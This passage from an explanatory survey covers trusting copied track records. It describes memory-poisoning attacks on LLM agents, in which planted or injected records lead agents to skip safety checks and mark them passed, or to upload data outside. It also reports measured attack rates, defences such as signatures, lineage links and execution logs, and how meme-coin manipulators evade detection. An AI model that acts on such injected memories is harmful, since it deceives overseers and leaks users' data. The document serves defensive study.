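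Their solution adds a second condition. An agent blocks an adviser only if the recommended option did badly and the agent has not recently changed its own favourite, so that it does not punish others for disagreeing while it is still unsure. The long-run factor then becomes K/n plus the number of malicious agents among the copier's neighbours. With 100 options, 20 honest agents and one malicious neighbour, the factor is 6, however many malicious agents are elsewhere in the network.

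In simulations on random networks, the old rule could do worse than no blocking when half of the possible links existed, and worse than learning alone when only a quarter did. A copier with few sources should therefore be slower to reject them.

### Experts who manage their own credibility

Many systems weight their advisers, or "experts", by past accuracy. In the standard multiplicative weights method, the forecaster multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed number ε below 1 whenever the expert is wrong. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) analyses a forecaster that combines two experts in this way. Each outcome is 0 or 1, the forecast is the weighted average of the two predictions, and the loss is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The honest expert is right with probability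 μ. The malicious expert knows every outcome and tries to make the forecaster's total loss as large as possible.

If the malicious expert must choose all its answers in advance, it can hardly do better than lying every time. Its weight then shrinks towards zero, and the forecaster's average loss approaches 1 − μ, the same as the honest expert's. An expert that can react to events does better, because it can lie while it is trusted and then regain the trust it loses.

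*Malicious Experts Versus the Multiplicative Weights Algorithm in Online Prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) describes a simple strategy of this kind. The malicious expert lies when its share of the total weight is at its starting level and tells the truth when its share is one step lower. The table shows five possible rounds. Both experts start with a weight of 1, and each error halves the weight of the expert that made it.

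| Round | Malicious expert's share | Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | lies | right | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | tells the truth | wrong | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | lies | wrong | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | lies | right | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | tells the truth | right | 0 |

The lie in round 1 halves the malicious expert's weight to 1/2. The honest expert's weight is still 1, so the malicious expert now has a third of the total. In round 2 the honest expert's mistake halves its weight too, so the shares are equal again. When both experts are right or both are wrong, the shares stay the same.

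If the honest expert is right 80 percent of the time, the malicious expert ends up with an equally accurate record, telling the truth in 80 percent of rounds but lying when its influence is greatest. The forecaster's average loss is 22.7 percent, compared with 20 percent if it followed the honest expert alone.

Harsher penalties make this worse. If each error removes 90 percent of an expert's weight, the malicious expert's share of the weight swings between 1/2 and 1/11, and the same strategy raises the loss to 26.5 percent. Bayraktar and colleagues prove that no strategy can push the long-run average loss above 1 − μ², which is 36 percent here.

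They also show that the forecaster can resist by penalizing errors less over time. An error in round t multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−√(8 ln 2/t)), which removes about 90 percent of the weight in round 1, 21 percent in round 100, and 2 percent in round 10,000. Whatever the malicious expert does, the forecaster's total loss over N rounds exceeds the honest expert's by at most about 2√((N/2) ln 2). For 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 118, or 1.2 percentage points per round, and the average excess shrinks towards zero as N grows.

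The guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the best expert available. If the honest expert is right 55 percent of the time, the forecaster can still expect to be wrong about 45 percent of the time. Like the tests that compare forecasters, this method needs at least one expert worth following. The agents in the bandit model avoid this problem by collectively testing all the options.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) applies similar scoring to teams of language models. The scoring raised accuracy in most tests of teams with three adversarial and two faithful agents, but the adversaries had instructions to introduce subtle errors, which are easier to counter than a well-timed lie.

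### Copying whoever earns more

An even simpler copier keeps no scores. If another player earned more than it did in the last round, it copies that player's action. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, ask how far an opponent can get ahead of such an imitator if the opponent knows the rule and can plan over an unlimited number of rounds. The idea came from an experiment in which people played a market game against several learning programs and, on average, easily beat all of them except the one that imitated the more successful player.

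In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 3 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If an imitator swerves, an opponent who goes straight gains a lead of 3. The imitator then copies her and keeps going straight. She can never add to her lead, because going straight now gives both of them 0, and swerving gives her 1 and the imitator 4.

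Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Once Beaten, Never Again*, extend this to a large class of two-player games, including many models of price competition and contributions to public goods. In these games, each action has a fixed strength, and a player's lead in one round is the difference between the strengths of the two actions. If the strengths are 1, 4 and 9 and the imitator starts at 1, the opponent can play 4 and gain 3, then play 9 and gain 5. The imitator then copies 9, the strongest action, and the opponent's total lead of 8 is no more than it could have won in a single round by playing 9 at the start.

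In rock-paper-scissors, every action loses to another, so an opponent can beat an imitator every round. If the imitator plays rock, the opponent plays paper and wins. The imitator then copies paper, and the opponent plays scissors. Duersch and colleagues prove that in two-player games with finitely many actions and the same choices and payoffs for both players, an opponent can build an unlimited lead only if the game contains such a cycle, meaning a set of actions in which each one loses to another in the set.

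Tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last action regardless of how it turned out, is easier to exploit than a rule that copies only successful actions. In one example, an opponent who cycles through three actions against tit-for-tat loses 1, wins 10 and loses 1, gaining 8 every three rounds. An imitator who copies only success would reach the strongest action and stay there. Copy trading is closer to tit-for-tat, because the platform repeats each order before anyone knows whether it will make money.

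The protection can also disappear when two opponents work together, and one person with two accounts could play both. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three firms whose product costs 10 per unit to make and sells for 100 minus the total quantity. In the first round, the imitator produces nothing, while two colluding firms produce 22.5 units each and earn 1,012.50 each. The imitator copies them and produces 22.5 units in the next round, when one colluder produces 68 and the other produces nothing. The price falls to 9.50, so the firm producing 68 units loses 34, the imitator loses 11.25, and the idle firm loses nothing. The imitator therefore copies the idle firm and produces nothing, and the cycle starts again.

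An imitator can also be hard to beat and still do badly. In chicken, if the opponent keeps going straight, the imitator earns 0 in every round after the first, although it would earn 1 each time by swerving.

These results require the imitator to see the other player's true payoff. Suppose the opponent in chicken can misreport hers. She goes straight while the imitator swerves, earns 4 to the imitator's 1, and reports a payoff of 0. The imitator doesn't copy her and keeps swerving, so she earns 3 more than it does in every round. If the imitator starts by going straight, she can first swerve and report a large false profit so that it copies her and swerves too. The blocking rule does not have this weakness because it uses only the copier's own rewards.

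### Feedback, stakes and tampering

All these methods need frequent feedback. Someone who chooses a fund once a year will never make the 230 tries that a gap of 0.2 requires. Even frequent feedback may not reveal a rare disaster, such as the collapse of a mimic's fund, until it happens.

The bandit model also assumes that each option's average reward stays the same. An adviser can lie about a restaurant's food but cannot change it, whereas a trader controls the reward for copying its trades and can change that reward at any time. The adaptive weights method allows for such changes, but the copier must find out after every round whether each expert was right.

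Learning from rewards also requires that no single mistake be too large. In the bandit model, a copier can lose at most 1 in any round, so one betrayal cannot outweigh thousands of good tips. Real stakes vary, and a leader can give honest advice on a hundred $10 trades before cheating on one worth $10,000. A copier can limit this risk by capping the amount it stakes on any one recommendation.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every kind of behaviour, on the assumption that any error is recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates the danger with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which a wrong choice traps the agent in a bad state permanently. Under some definitions of regret, a trapped agent would count as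 successful, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor for help, so their approach helps only a copier that already has a mentor it can trust. They prove that in general the agent must either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, although it can ask less and less often if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn.

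Finally, the attacker must not be able to alter the copier's rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that share all the rewards they observe. An attacker who changes the rewards of just one agent can make the whole group choose the worst option almost all the time. Whenever that agent tries a better option, the attacker lowers the reward it sees enough to keep the option's shared average below that of the worst one. The group soon stops trying the better options, so the attacker has little left to change. The total alteration needed grows as K log(T) for K options and T rounds, regardless of the number of agents. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 for 100 options and a million rounds.

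Copiers can tolerate a limited amount of tampering with their rewards. The algorithm of Hu and colleagues incurs an extra loss proportional to the total size of the changes, and earlier work showed that some such loss is generally unavoidable. But a leader may be able to tamper cheaply. A trader who owns most of a thinly traded token can raise its price with a few small purchases, and the copiers will see a profit in their accounts until they try to sell.

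## The view that copied experience needs proof of origin

An agent can judge its advisers by its own rewards only if it remembers its past correctly. Many agents built on language models store records of their past in files or databases where other people's text can end up. If an attacker adds a false success to these records, the agent mistakes it for its own experience and doesn't consider whether to trust an adviser. Srivastava and He argue that an agent should therefore check where a stored success came from before imitating it.

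### How agents reuse past successes

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next unless a program saves some text and puts it into a later prompt. Some agents save finished tasks this way. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes two such designs. Retrieval-augmented planning saves successful attempts and looks them up when a similar task arrives. ExpeL also saves failures and has the model draw lessons from both.

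Srivastava and He studied DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent in a framework called MetaGPT. It works in a cycle:

1. A user makes a request, such as cleaning up a table.
2. The agent searches its store in two ways. One search looks for records that share words with the request. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The agent puts every record that either search finds into the prompt as an example, and the language model then writes and runs code for the new task.
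4. If the task counts as successful, the agent saves the request and the steps it took as a new record.

No step in this cycle checks who wrote a record. The agent treats a record's similarity to the current request as a reason to imitate it, so it will copy a planted record that resembles a common request as readily as a real one.

### A false history in a project file

In the MemoryGraft attack, the attacker writes what looks like ordinary project documentation, such as a README file, and includes code in it. When the agent reads the file and runs the code, the code creates a set of records and saves it where later sessions will load it, so the attacker never touches the agent's memory store directly. Most of the records give sensible advice, but a few present unsafe shortcuts as past successes, such as skipping a check and marking it as passed, or uploading data to an outside address.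 These few carry labels like "validated" and "safe". The records stay until somebody clears the store, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything more.

Srivastava and He tested this in December 2025 on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The store held 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones, and each search returned its three best matches. Over 12 ordinary requests the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 were poisoned, compared with about four if records had been picked at random. The agent searched by wording and by meaning, which helped the attacker because a poisoned record needed to match a request in only one of the two.

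The test was small, and the researchers wrote both the records and the requests by hand. The attacker's file also supplied the 100 harmless records, so the poisoned ones did not compete with a long history of real work. The attack required the attacker to know which files the agent would read, and the agent to run code it found in a document. An attacker with that much influence could often do damage immediately, but the false records allow the damage to continue.

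The figure of 23 out of 48 also measures only retrieval, not how often the agent went on to do something unsafe. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, rebuilt the attack as test scenarios for eight models and counted the agents' actions. Without a defence, the agents did what the attacker wanted 41 percent of the time.

### Signing what the agent has done

The remedy that Srivastava and He propose uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that a program computes from a text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. The scheme has four steps:

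1. The agent keeps its private key in a protected part of the computer, out of reach of the documents it reads.
2. When it finishes a task and the environment confirms the result, it computes a short fingerprint of the request and the steps, and signs that.
3. It stores the request, the steps and the signature together.
4. When a later search finds a record, the agent checks the signature and discards the record if the check fails.

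The attacker's file cannot access the key, so its records would never reach the prompt. As a fallback in case the key leaks, Srivastava and He suggest scoring each retrieved record for how likely it is to break the agent's safety rules and dropping the risky ones. They report no test of either idea.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested a similar scheme, in which a server tags each new memory with a code computed from its content and a secret key. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, answered 15 questions about the policies of an imaginary company, such as its spending limits. Attackers who wrote false policies straight into the database made the agent repeat them in 93 to 100 percent of cases. With the tags, these attacks never succeeded. But when false policies arrived through the normal route and received valid tags, the attack still succeeded 93 to 100 percent of the time.

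A signature on a stored success is strong evidence of which agent made the record and that nobody has altered it, as long as the key stays secret. It is evidence that the task succeeded only if the signer properly checked the result before signing.

Srivastava and He ask for such a check, so their scheme is stricter than one that signs everything the agent saves. How much this helps depends on what the check covers. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a customer file, and a note in the project folder recommends an outside service that does it faster. The agent uploads the file and gets back a clean copy. The environment confirms that the copy is clean, and the agent signs the record. The store now contains a validly signed example of leaking customer data.

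### When the agent signs the poison itself

The main objection to signing is that hostile content can enter during the agent's own work, as in that example. Several studies from 2026 measured how often such content ends up in memory and what it does there. The newest, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), followed a single hostile instruction through a long series of tasks. Its benchmark has 155 such series, covering office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, and works with five memory systems.

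In each run, the researchers added the instruction once to something the agent read, such as an e-mail, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. The attacker could not write to the memory, but the memory system stored the instruction by itself, so an agent that signs whatever it saves would have signed the instruction too.

The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 series that stayed within one area of work. For these results, another model had first improved the instruction using feedback from practice runs.

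| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction | Later tasks in which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 30% |

With the original wording, the agents obeyed the instruction in only 8 to 21 percent of later tasks. Even when the instruction was in their context, they followed it only 14 to 24 percent of the time. Retrieval is therefore a poor measure of harm, which is a reason to read MemoryGraft's retrieval figure of 23 out of 48 cautiously.

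The instruction also spread. When an agent obeys it, the memory system may save that session as a new entry that also contains the instruction. With A-MEM and the improved wording, 63 percent of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved some from these later entries. Deleting the original memory would not have removed them, and each would have carried the agent's own signature.

A fuller memory weakened the attack. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues first loaded about 48 harmless conversations into memory and then mixed tasks from all four areas. The agents obeyed in at most 5.3 percent of later tasks, and the agent using Letta never obeyed. The agent using Memora still obeyed at least once in 45 percent of runs. The study did not test any defences.

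In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false claims about the user, rather than instructions, in documents such as news articles and legal filings, and tested whether six assistants would save them. When the assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of false preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64 percent. For false memories meant to change what an agent does, the rate ranged from 6.5 percent for Claude to 97 percent for GPT-5.4. When such a memory came up in a related task, it influenced the agent's actions 60 to 89 percent of the time. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory in a related task, worked in 3 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the model.

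Warnings in the prompt helped some models much more than others. With a carefully optimised warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2 percent of false preferences and beliefs, down from 95 percent without it. An adaptive adversary, who knows the defence and changes behaviour to get past it, raised the rate to 64.6 percent. The same warning protected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against both versions of the attack.

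Torres and colleagues sent false information by e-mail and calendar invitation to five kinds of memory agent, each running on four different models. The agents saved it about 98 percent of the time, and it changed their behaviour in about 60 percent of tests. ExpeL, the design that stores past attempts, was the least affected, at 28 to 63 percent. The researchers think this is because ExpeL treats memories as earlier examples, while the other agents treat them as facts. This is mildly reassuring for agents that copy successes, but ExpeL also obeyed an ordinary injected command 92 percent of the time, while most of the others almost always ignored it.

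Their defence has a language model score each new memory for its source and potential for harm before saving it, and screens memories again when they are retrieved. The strictest version reduced successful attacks to under 12 percent on three of the models and to 20 percent on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The attackers in this test did not know about the defence.

Sharma tested the objection against a signing scheme. The attacker talked to the agent, which wrote the false policy into its own memory and signed it. The agent then retrieved the policy every time, and checking signatures could not filter it out. Without a further defence, the agent gave the false answer in 65.3 percent of trials.

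Random sampling reduced this to 5.3 percent. The agent retrieves 20 signed memories, draws five of them at random, and answers from those alone. It does this five times. A separate call to the same model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the agent returns an answer with the most common label. If one of the 20 memories is false, each draw has a 25 percent chance of including it. The attacker needs it in at least three of the five draws, which happens 10.4 percent of the time.

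That protection weakens quickly as false memories accumulate. With two among the 20, the attacker's maximum chance rises to 40 percent, and with three, to 68 percent. Someone who can keep talking to the agent can keep adding false memories unless the operator limits how much each user can write to the agent's memory. The method also takes ten model calls per question instead of one.

### Tracing a memory to its source

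Another response is to record what each memory came from as well as who wrote it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) keeps the signatures and adds links from each new memory to the older ones that influenced it. Each link has a weight between 0 and 1. If a chain of high-weight links leads back to an outside source, such as a web page, the system treats the memory as untrusted even though the agent signed it. The agent can still recall the memory but cannot use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment.

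Ouyang and Hou compared this with signatures alone on three kinds of attack. Signatures alone stopped one kind but failed against an attack modelled on MemoryGraft and against memories that the agent had derived from hostile text. Adding the links stopped all three. These tests used scripted behaviour instead of a live model. In a separate test with a live model and a deliberately vulnerable set-up, the attack succeeded on all six banking tasks with signatures alone and on none with the links added.

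The system has to estimate how strongly one memory influenced another, and the estimates can weaken as text passes through several summaries. In one simulation, the estimate is 0.9 for the first rewriting and falls by 30 percent with each further one, so it reaches 0.22 at the fifth. A system that ignores links below 0.3 would catch the first four rewritings and miss the fifth.

Louck calls this kind of concealment laundering and describes three forms: the agent can summarise the hostile text in its own words, a trusted tool can repeat it, or several planted items can seem to confirm one another. In tests on eight models, laundered memories led undefended agents to take the attacker's action 68 percent of the time. Louck's version of a link-based defence reduced this only to 47 percent, because it trusted a memory whenever it could not establish a link. A stricter version that distrusted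 such memories stopped the attacks that used summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear, and it still allowed 74 percent of attacks that came through a trusted tool.

Louck's own defence labels each item by the channel it arrives through, and everything the agent derives from that item inherits the label. If an e-mail gives a new bank account for a supplier, the agent may mention the number, but it cannot pay into the account unless two independent trusted sources confirm it, such as the company's register and the bank, or the user approves that exact payment. In the tests, no laundered attack succeeded, and the agents could still carry out every legitimate action that had such confirmation.

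This result depends on the labels being right, which Louck assumes. If an attacker controls a channel that the system trusts, the hostile text gets a trusted label. A false memory can still bias an ordinary answer, because the rule covers only actions with consequences. Most useful tasks also involve outside documents, so much of what an agent learns from experience would carry the untrusted label, and the agent would often need confirmation before acting on its own past successes.

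### Checking that the work happened

Knowing the source of a record does not show that the success it describes was real. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) studied false memories in which the agent has already completed a safety step, such as checking the source of a medical record. An agent that relies on such a memory skips the step. When the false memory was worded innocuously, GPT-4o skipped the step in 98 percent of trials. Signatures made no difference, because the attacker had taken over a plug-in with permission to write and sign memories.

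The smaller Llama 3.1 8B skipped the step in only 44 percent of trials, apparently because it often missed the hint that the work was already done. Rahman and Kim conclude that the attack becomes more effective as models improve. But their three models are all old, and a difference between one small model and two larger ones is weak evidence of a trend.

Their defence relies on a separate log instead of the agent's memory. The log records each safety step, and only the code that carries out the agent's actions can write to it. Every entry includes an authentication code computed from the previous entry with a secret key, so a change anywhere breaks the chain. When the agent tries to skip a step, the program looks for an entry showing that the same step has run for the same item. If there is none, it runs the step.

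With this log, the reworded attack failed in all 300 trials on each model, and the log never blocked a legitimate skip. Matching the item was essential. A simpler version checked only that the step had run at some point, so an attacker could use the real check of one medical record to skip the check of another.

An agent that repeated every safety step regardless of its memory was just as safe, so the log's benefit is the work it saves. The log protects only decisions a developer has connected to it. An old entry also stays valid after the underlying data have changed, unless the developer sets an expiry date.

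An agent that copies past successes could use a log of this kind as proof that a command ran and, if the log also stored the output, that a set of tests passed. The log could not prove that the tests covered what mattered, or that the attacker had not suggested easier ones. Someone who does not benefit from the record still has to decide what counts as success.

### Shared skills and reputations

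The same distinctions apply when agents take experience from each other. A skill is a package of instructions or code that gives an agent a new ability, and public registries let anyone publish one. In the two OpenClaw cases from 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly and the company Silverfort each published a skill under an identity they controlled and inflated its download count. A publisher's signature would have been valid in both cases, because the file was what its publisher had uploaded and only the download count was false.

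Signed publishing does help in other ways. It stops an outsider from replacing a popular skill with a malicious copy, and it lets an agent recognise updates from a publisher it has used before. It also makes it possible to block everything a dishonest publisher has signed, although the publisher can get around the block by registering under a new name.

Identity checks make new names more expensive, and can make popularity more expensive to fake. If the registry had counted one download per verified account, and each account had cost $2 to obtain, O'Reilly's 4,000 downloads would have cost $8,000. That might deter a prankster but not a thief who expects to steal more. The download count still wouldn't show that the skill works, because real people also download bad software.

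Attested execution goes further by having a trusted component, often protected hardware, sign a statement that a particular program ran on a particular input and gave a particular output. A registry that counted only attested runs could ignore bare download requests. But a publisher could still inflate the count with true statements by running the skill thousands of times on easy tasks.

Ratings of agents have a similar weakness. A registry could require a signed receipt with each rating to prove that the reviewer had paid for the work. But an owner with two accounts could hire their own agent, pay themselves and leave an excellent review with an authentic receipt, as in wash trading. Louck's rule that two independent sources must agree would help only if the registry could tell whether the accounts belong to different people. Public blockchains have the same limitation, since they show which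 accounts traded but not who owns them.

An agent can get better evidence that a skill works by testing it on new tasks that the publisher did not choose, in an isolated environment where failure does no harm. The signature is then needed only to confirm that the agent installs the version it tested. Testing cannot rule out a skill that behaves well during the trial and waits for a particular cue before doing harm.

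## The view that fabricated records show in behaviour

Faking a record involves steps such as opening accounts, moving money between them and trading at the right moments, and some of these steps leave traces. A copier can therefore examine how the leader's account and the accounts around it behave, as well as the record itself. Public blockchains suit this approach because every trade is visible. Luo and colleagues applied it to copy trading in meme coins, cryptocurrencies that start as internet jokes and whose prices depend mainly on hype.

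### How the market sets prices

The study covers pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a meme coin on the Solana blockchain and start selling it immediately. Buyers pay in SOL, Solana's currency, plus a 1 percent fee. Tracking sites such as GMGN rank wallets (blockchain accounts) by returns or number of trades, and let users copy a wallet's trades with a single click.

Traders on pump.fun buy from and sell to a pool instead of each other, and a formula called a bonding curve sets the price. If the pool holds Y tokens of a coin and X SOL, then X × Y always equals a constant k. Both amounts include a fixed virtual reserve, so the coin has a price before anyone has bought it. A buyer pays k/(Y − d) − k/Y SOL for d tokens.

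Suppose k is 100,000 and the pool holds 1,000 tokens and 100 SOL. Someone who buys 100 tokens leaves 900 in the pool, which must now hold 111.11 SOL, so the buyer pays 11.11 SOL. The next 100 tokens cost 13.89 SOL, and the 100 after that cost 17.86. Selling reverses these steps, so someone who buys and then sells gets the same amount back, minus fees, if nobody else trades in between.

### How copying creates the leader's profit

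Suppose a leader buys 100 tokens and a copier's software immediately repeats the order. The leader then sells, and the software copies the sale. The table ignores fees.

| Trade | Tokens left in the pool | SOL paid or received |
|---|---|---|
| Leader buys 100 | 900 | pays 11.11 |
| Copier buys 100 | 800 | pays 13.89 |
| Leader sells 100 | 900 | receives 13.89 |
| Copier sells 100 | 1,000 | receives 11.11 |

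The leader gains 2.78 SOL, a return of 25 percent, and the copier loses the same amount, or 20 percent of what it paid. Without the copier's order, the leader would have sold for 11.11 SOL and gained nothing.

If a second copier follows the first, the leader gains 6.75 SOL, the first copier breaks even and the second loses 6.75 SOL. The first copier breaks even only because the second buys another 100 tokens after it and still holds them when the first sells.

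Luo and colleagues call the gap between the leader's return and the copier's the imitation penalty. They prove that a copier who repeats every trade immediately afterwards always does worse than the leader. When the leader buys d tokens from a pool of Y, the copier pays Y/(Y − 2d) times as much for the same number of tokens. This factor is 1.25 in the example, but about 1.02 if the leader buys 10 tokens instead of 100. Copiers of honest leaders face the penalty too, but they can still profit if enough other people buy later.

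### How a manipulator hides

The adversary in the study can create many wallets and control them with scripts. It works in five steps:

1. Choose a wallet whose past profits will attract copiers on a tracking site or social media.
2. Create a coin, or find a new one, and buy it while it is cheap.
3. Spread the purchases over several wallets to hide how much of the coin one person owns.
4. Trade back and forth and post enthusiastic comments, so that the coin looks popular.
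5. Sell from all the wallets once the copiers have bought. The profit improves the record and the cycle can start again.

A careless manipulator creates the coin and buys it with the same wallet. Pump.fun labels the creator's wallet and displays how much each wallet holds, so a careful copier can avoid the coin. A bundle bot avoids this detection by buying through several new wallets in the same block as the launch. A block is a batch of transactions processed together, and Solana produces one about every 0.4 seconds. A sniper bot waits for someone else to create a coin and buys it within the next few blocks.

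### Four signatures

To detect bundle bots, Luo and colleagues check whether any wallet other than the creator's bought the coin in the same block in which it launched. Solana has no public queue of pending transactions, so an outsider has almost no chance to learn about a coin and buy it within that block. Such a purchase suggests that the buyer and the creator planned it together.

The rule for sniper bots similarly flags a coin if a wallet other than the creator's bought it within the next five blocks, or about two seconds, because people cannot react that fast.

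Bump bots repeatedly buy and sell the same amount of a coin. Pump.fun moves a coin to its front page whenever somebody trades it, so these trades keep the coin visible. The detection rule counts flips, which are pairs of consecutive trades of equal size in opposite directions. It divides the number of flips by one plus the wallet's net change in holdings, and flags the wallet if the result is at least 50. For example, a wallet that makes 60 trades, alternately buying and selling 1,000 tokens, has 59 flips. Its holdings don't change overall, so the result is 59 and the rule flags it.

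To detect comment bots, a language model compares the comments on each coin with examples written by people and by bots. Bots tend to post short slogans about how far the price will rise, while people more often give reasons or reply to another user. The rule flags a coin if the model attributes more than one comment to bots.

Luo and colleagues found bundle bots in about a quarter of their 6,000 coins, and sniper bots were widespread. Coins with and without these two kinds of bot had similar price histories, so these bots seem mainly to move profits from slow buyers to fast ones. Coins with bump bots or comment bots reached higher peaks and took longer to collapse. The bump and comment bots may have caused this by attracting buyers, or their owners may have chosen coins that were already doing well.

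### What the simple rules miss

A manipulator can avoid both timing rules with a gradual bundle, in which the hidden wallets buy over many blocks instead of all at once. The money can also pass through several layers of other accounts first. Each purchase then looks like one an ordinary buyer might make. Luo and colleagues offer no rule for this case. They note that experienced traders look at the price chart, because scripted buying tends to produce unusually regular patterns, and they show the chart to one of their language-model agents.

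Small changes in behaviour defeat the other rules too. If the wallet with 59 flips buys one extra token and keeps it, its score falls to 29.5, well below the threshold. The sniper rule can also flag an honest leader's coin, because it applies even if the fast buyer has no connection to the leader.

### Using the signatures to choose a leader

Luo and colleagues then tested whether signatures help a copier choose whom to follow. Whenever a wallet bought a coin for the first time, the system had to predict whether the wallet would profit from it. The researchers sorted the purchases by time and used the first 70 percent for training, the next 15 percent for tuning and the last 15 percent for testing, so that a model could not learn from trades that happened after the ones it had to predict.

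Their system has three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end before any of the coins existed. The wallet agent analyses the trader's record, including average return, number of trades and t-statistic. The coin agent receives the results of the four detection rules, the comments and the price chart. The timing agent analyses how soon after the launch the wallet bought, at what price and in what quantity. Each agent also receives worked examples of how to reason about such data.

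Each agent answers true or false. The system uses the probability the model assigned to "true" as the agent's confidence, and combines the three confidences using weights chosen on the tuning data. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear model, a neural network and XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. These models received the trading figures and the results of the detection rules, but not the charts or the comment text.

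The main measure of accuracy was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen profitable purchase above a randomly chosen unprofitable one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. XGBoost had the highest AUC, closely followed by the three agents at about 0.72. The same agents without the worked examples did worst.

To find out what each agent contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time:

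| Version | AUC | Leaders' average return | Copiers' average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | about 0.72 | 14% | 3% |
| Without the timing agent | 0.69 | 10.5% | 1.2% |
| Without the coin agent | 0.65 | 8.4% | −5.9% |
| Without the wallet agent | 0.64 | 7.5% | −6.7% |

Removing the coin agent, which sees the signatures, turns copiers' profit into a loss. But the wallet agent matters slightly more, and it relies on past returns, which Foster and Young showed an unskilled manager can manufacture. Its requirements include a t-statistic above 1.645. The system therefore supplements the track record with behaviour rather than replacing it. The test doesn't show how much the four rules contribute, because removing the coin agent also removes the comments and the chart.

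### Why the most accurate model lost money

The three-agent method was the only one whose copiers would have made money on average. XGBoost ranked wallets more accurately and chose profitable ones, but their copiers would have lost money.

The models learned to predict whether the leader would profit, however small the profit, so a model can predict correctly and still pick a leader whose copiers lose money. For the leaders that the agents chose, copying cost about 11 percentage points, the difference between 14 and 3 percent. At that cost, a copier would lose 6 percent by following a leader who reliably earns 5 percent.

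The 3 percent is also a calculated return, which Luo and colleagues got by applying their formula to recorded trades and assuming that a single copier immediately repeats each trade in full. Even a short delay could wipe out such a small profit. In *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad*, Gafarov (2026) simulated a simple strategy that buys a pump.fun coin once its pool has taken in 10 SOL. After fees and an allowance for worse prices, the strategy earned 0.6 percent per trade, but with a one-second delay it lost 9.9 percent.

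Training on profit can also teach the model to copy manipulators. A manipulator who sells to copiers makes a real profit, so their wallet appears in the training data as a good one to copy. The model learns to find wallets that make money, whether through skill or at their copiers' expense. In one worked example, the coin agent treats a bump bot as a mildly good sign because false demand can attract real buyers. A copier that follows this reasoning is betting that it can sell before the false demand disappears.

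Finally, the study didn't test the system against manipulators who were trying to avoid it, because the system did not exist yet when the manipulators in the data were active.

### Finding wallets that act together

The timing rules apply to one coin at a time and don't identify which wallets belong together. Researchers have used similarly simple rules to look for wash trading on other markets. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) examined 6.4 million trades in 600 markets on Polymarket. Its rule flags a trade if an account trades with itself, or if two accounts trade and then swap sides within 128 blocks. In the median market, the rule flagged 0.97 percent of trades.

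That figure is a lower bound because the rule only detects pairs of accounts that swap sides. It misses circles in which A sells to B, B sells to C and C sells back to A. Such circles need few participants. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) reports that wash trading in meme coins involves 2.84 accounts on average.

Another method is to group wallets by the address that first sent them funds. *ZAPs* (2026), which describes a system for distributing rewards to blockchain users, does this but leaves out exchanges and similar services because they send money to many unrelated people. It then measures how much the wallets in a group differ by dividing the standard deviation of each kind of activity by its mean and averaging the results. If five wallets funded by one address made 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 trades, the ratio for trades would be about 0.03. If they made 2, 11, 22,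 25 and 40, it would be about 0.65. A low average ratio among wallets with the same funder suggests that they have a single owner.

The most extensive attempt is Gafarov's study, which covers all 200,443 coins launched on pump.fun during 88 hours in September 2026. It links two wallets if they repeatedly buy the same new coins early, receive money from the same source, sign transactions together or send their proceeds to the same place. At each moment, it uses only information that was already available. The method produced 23,710 groups, 43 percent of which contained just one wallet, usually that of someone who launched coins repeatedly.

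The groups behaved differently from other buyers. When at least two known members bought a coin in its first minute, they bought about 4 seconds earlier than the coin's other early buyers. They also took out 0.17 SOL more per coin than buyers with similar timing and spending.

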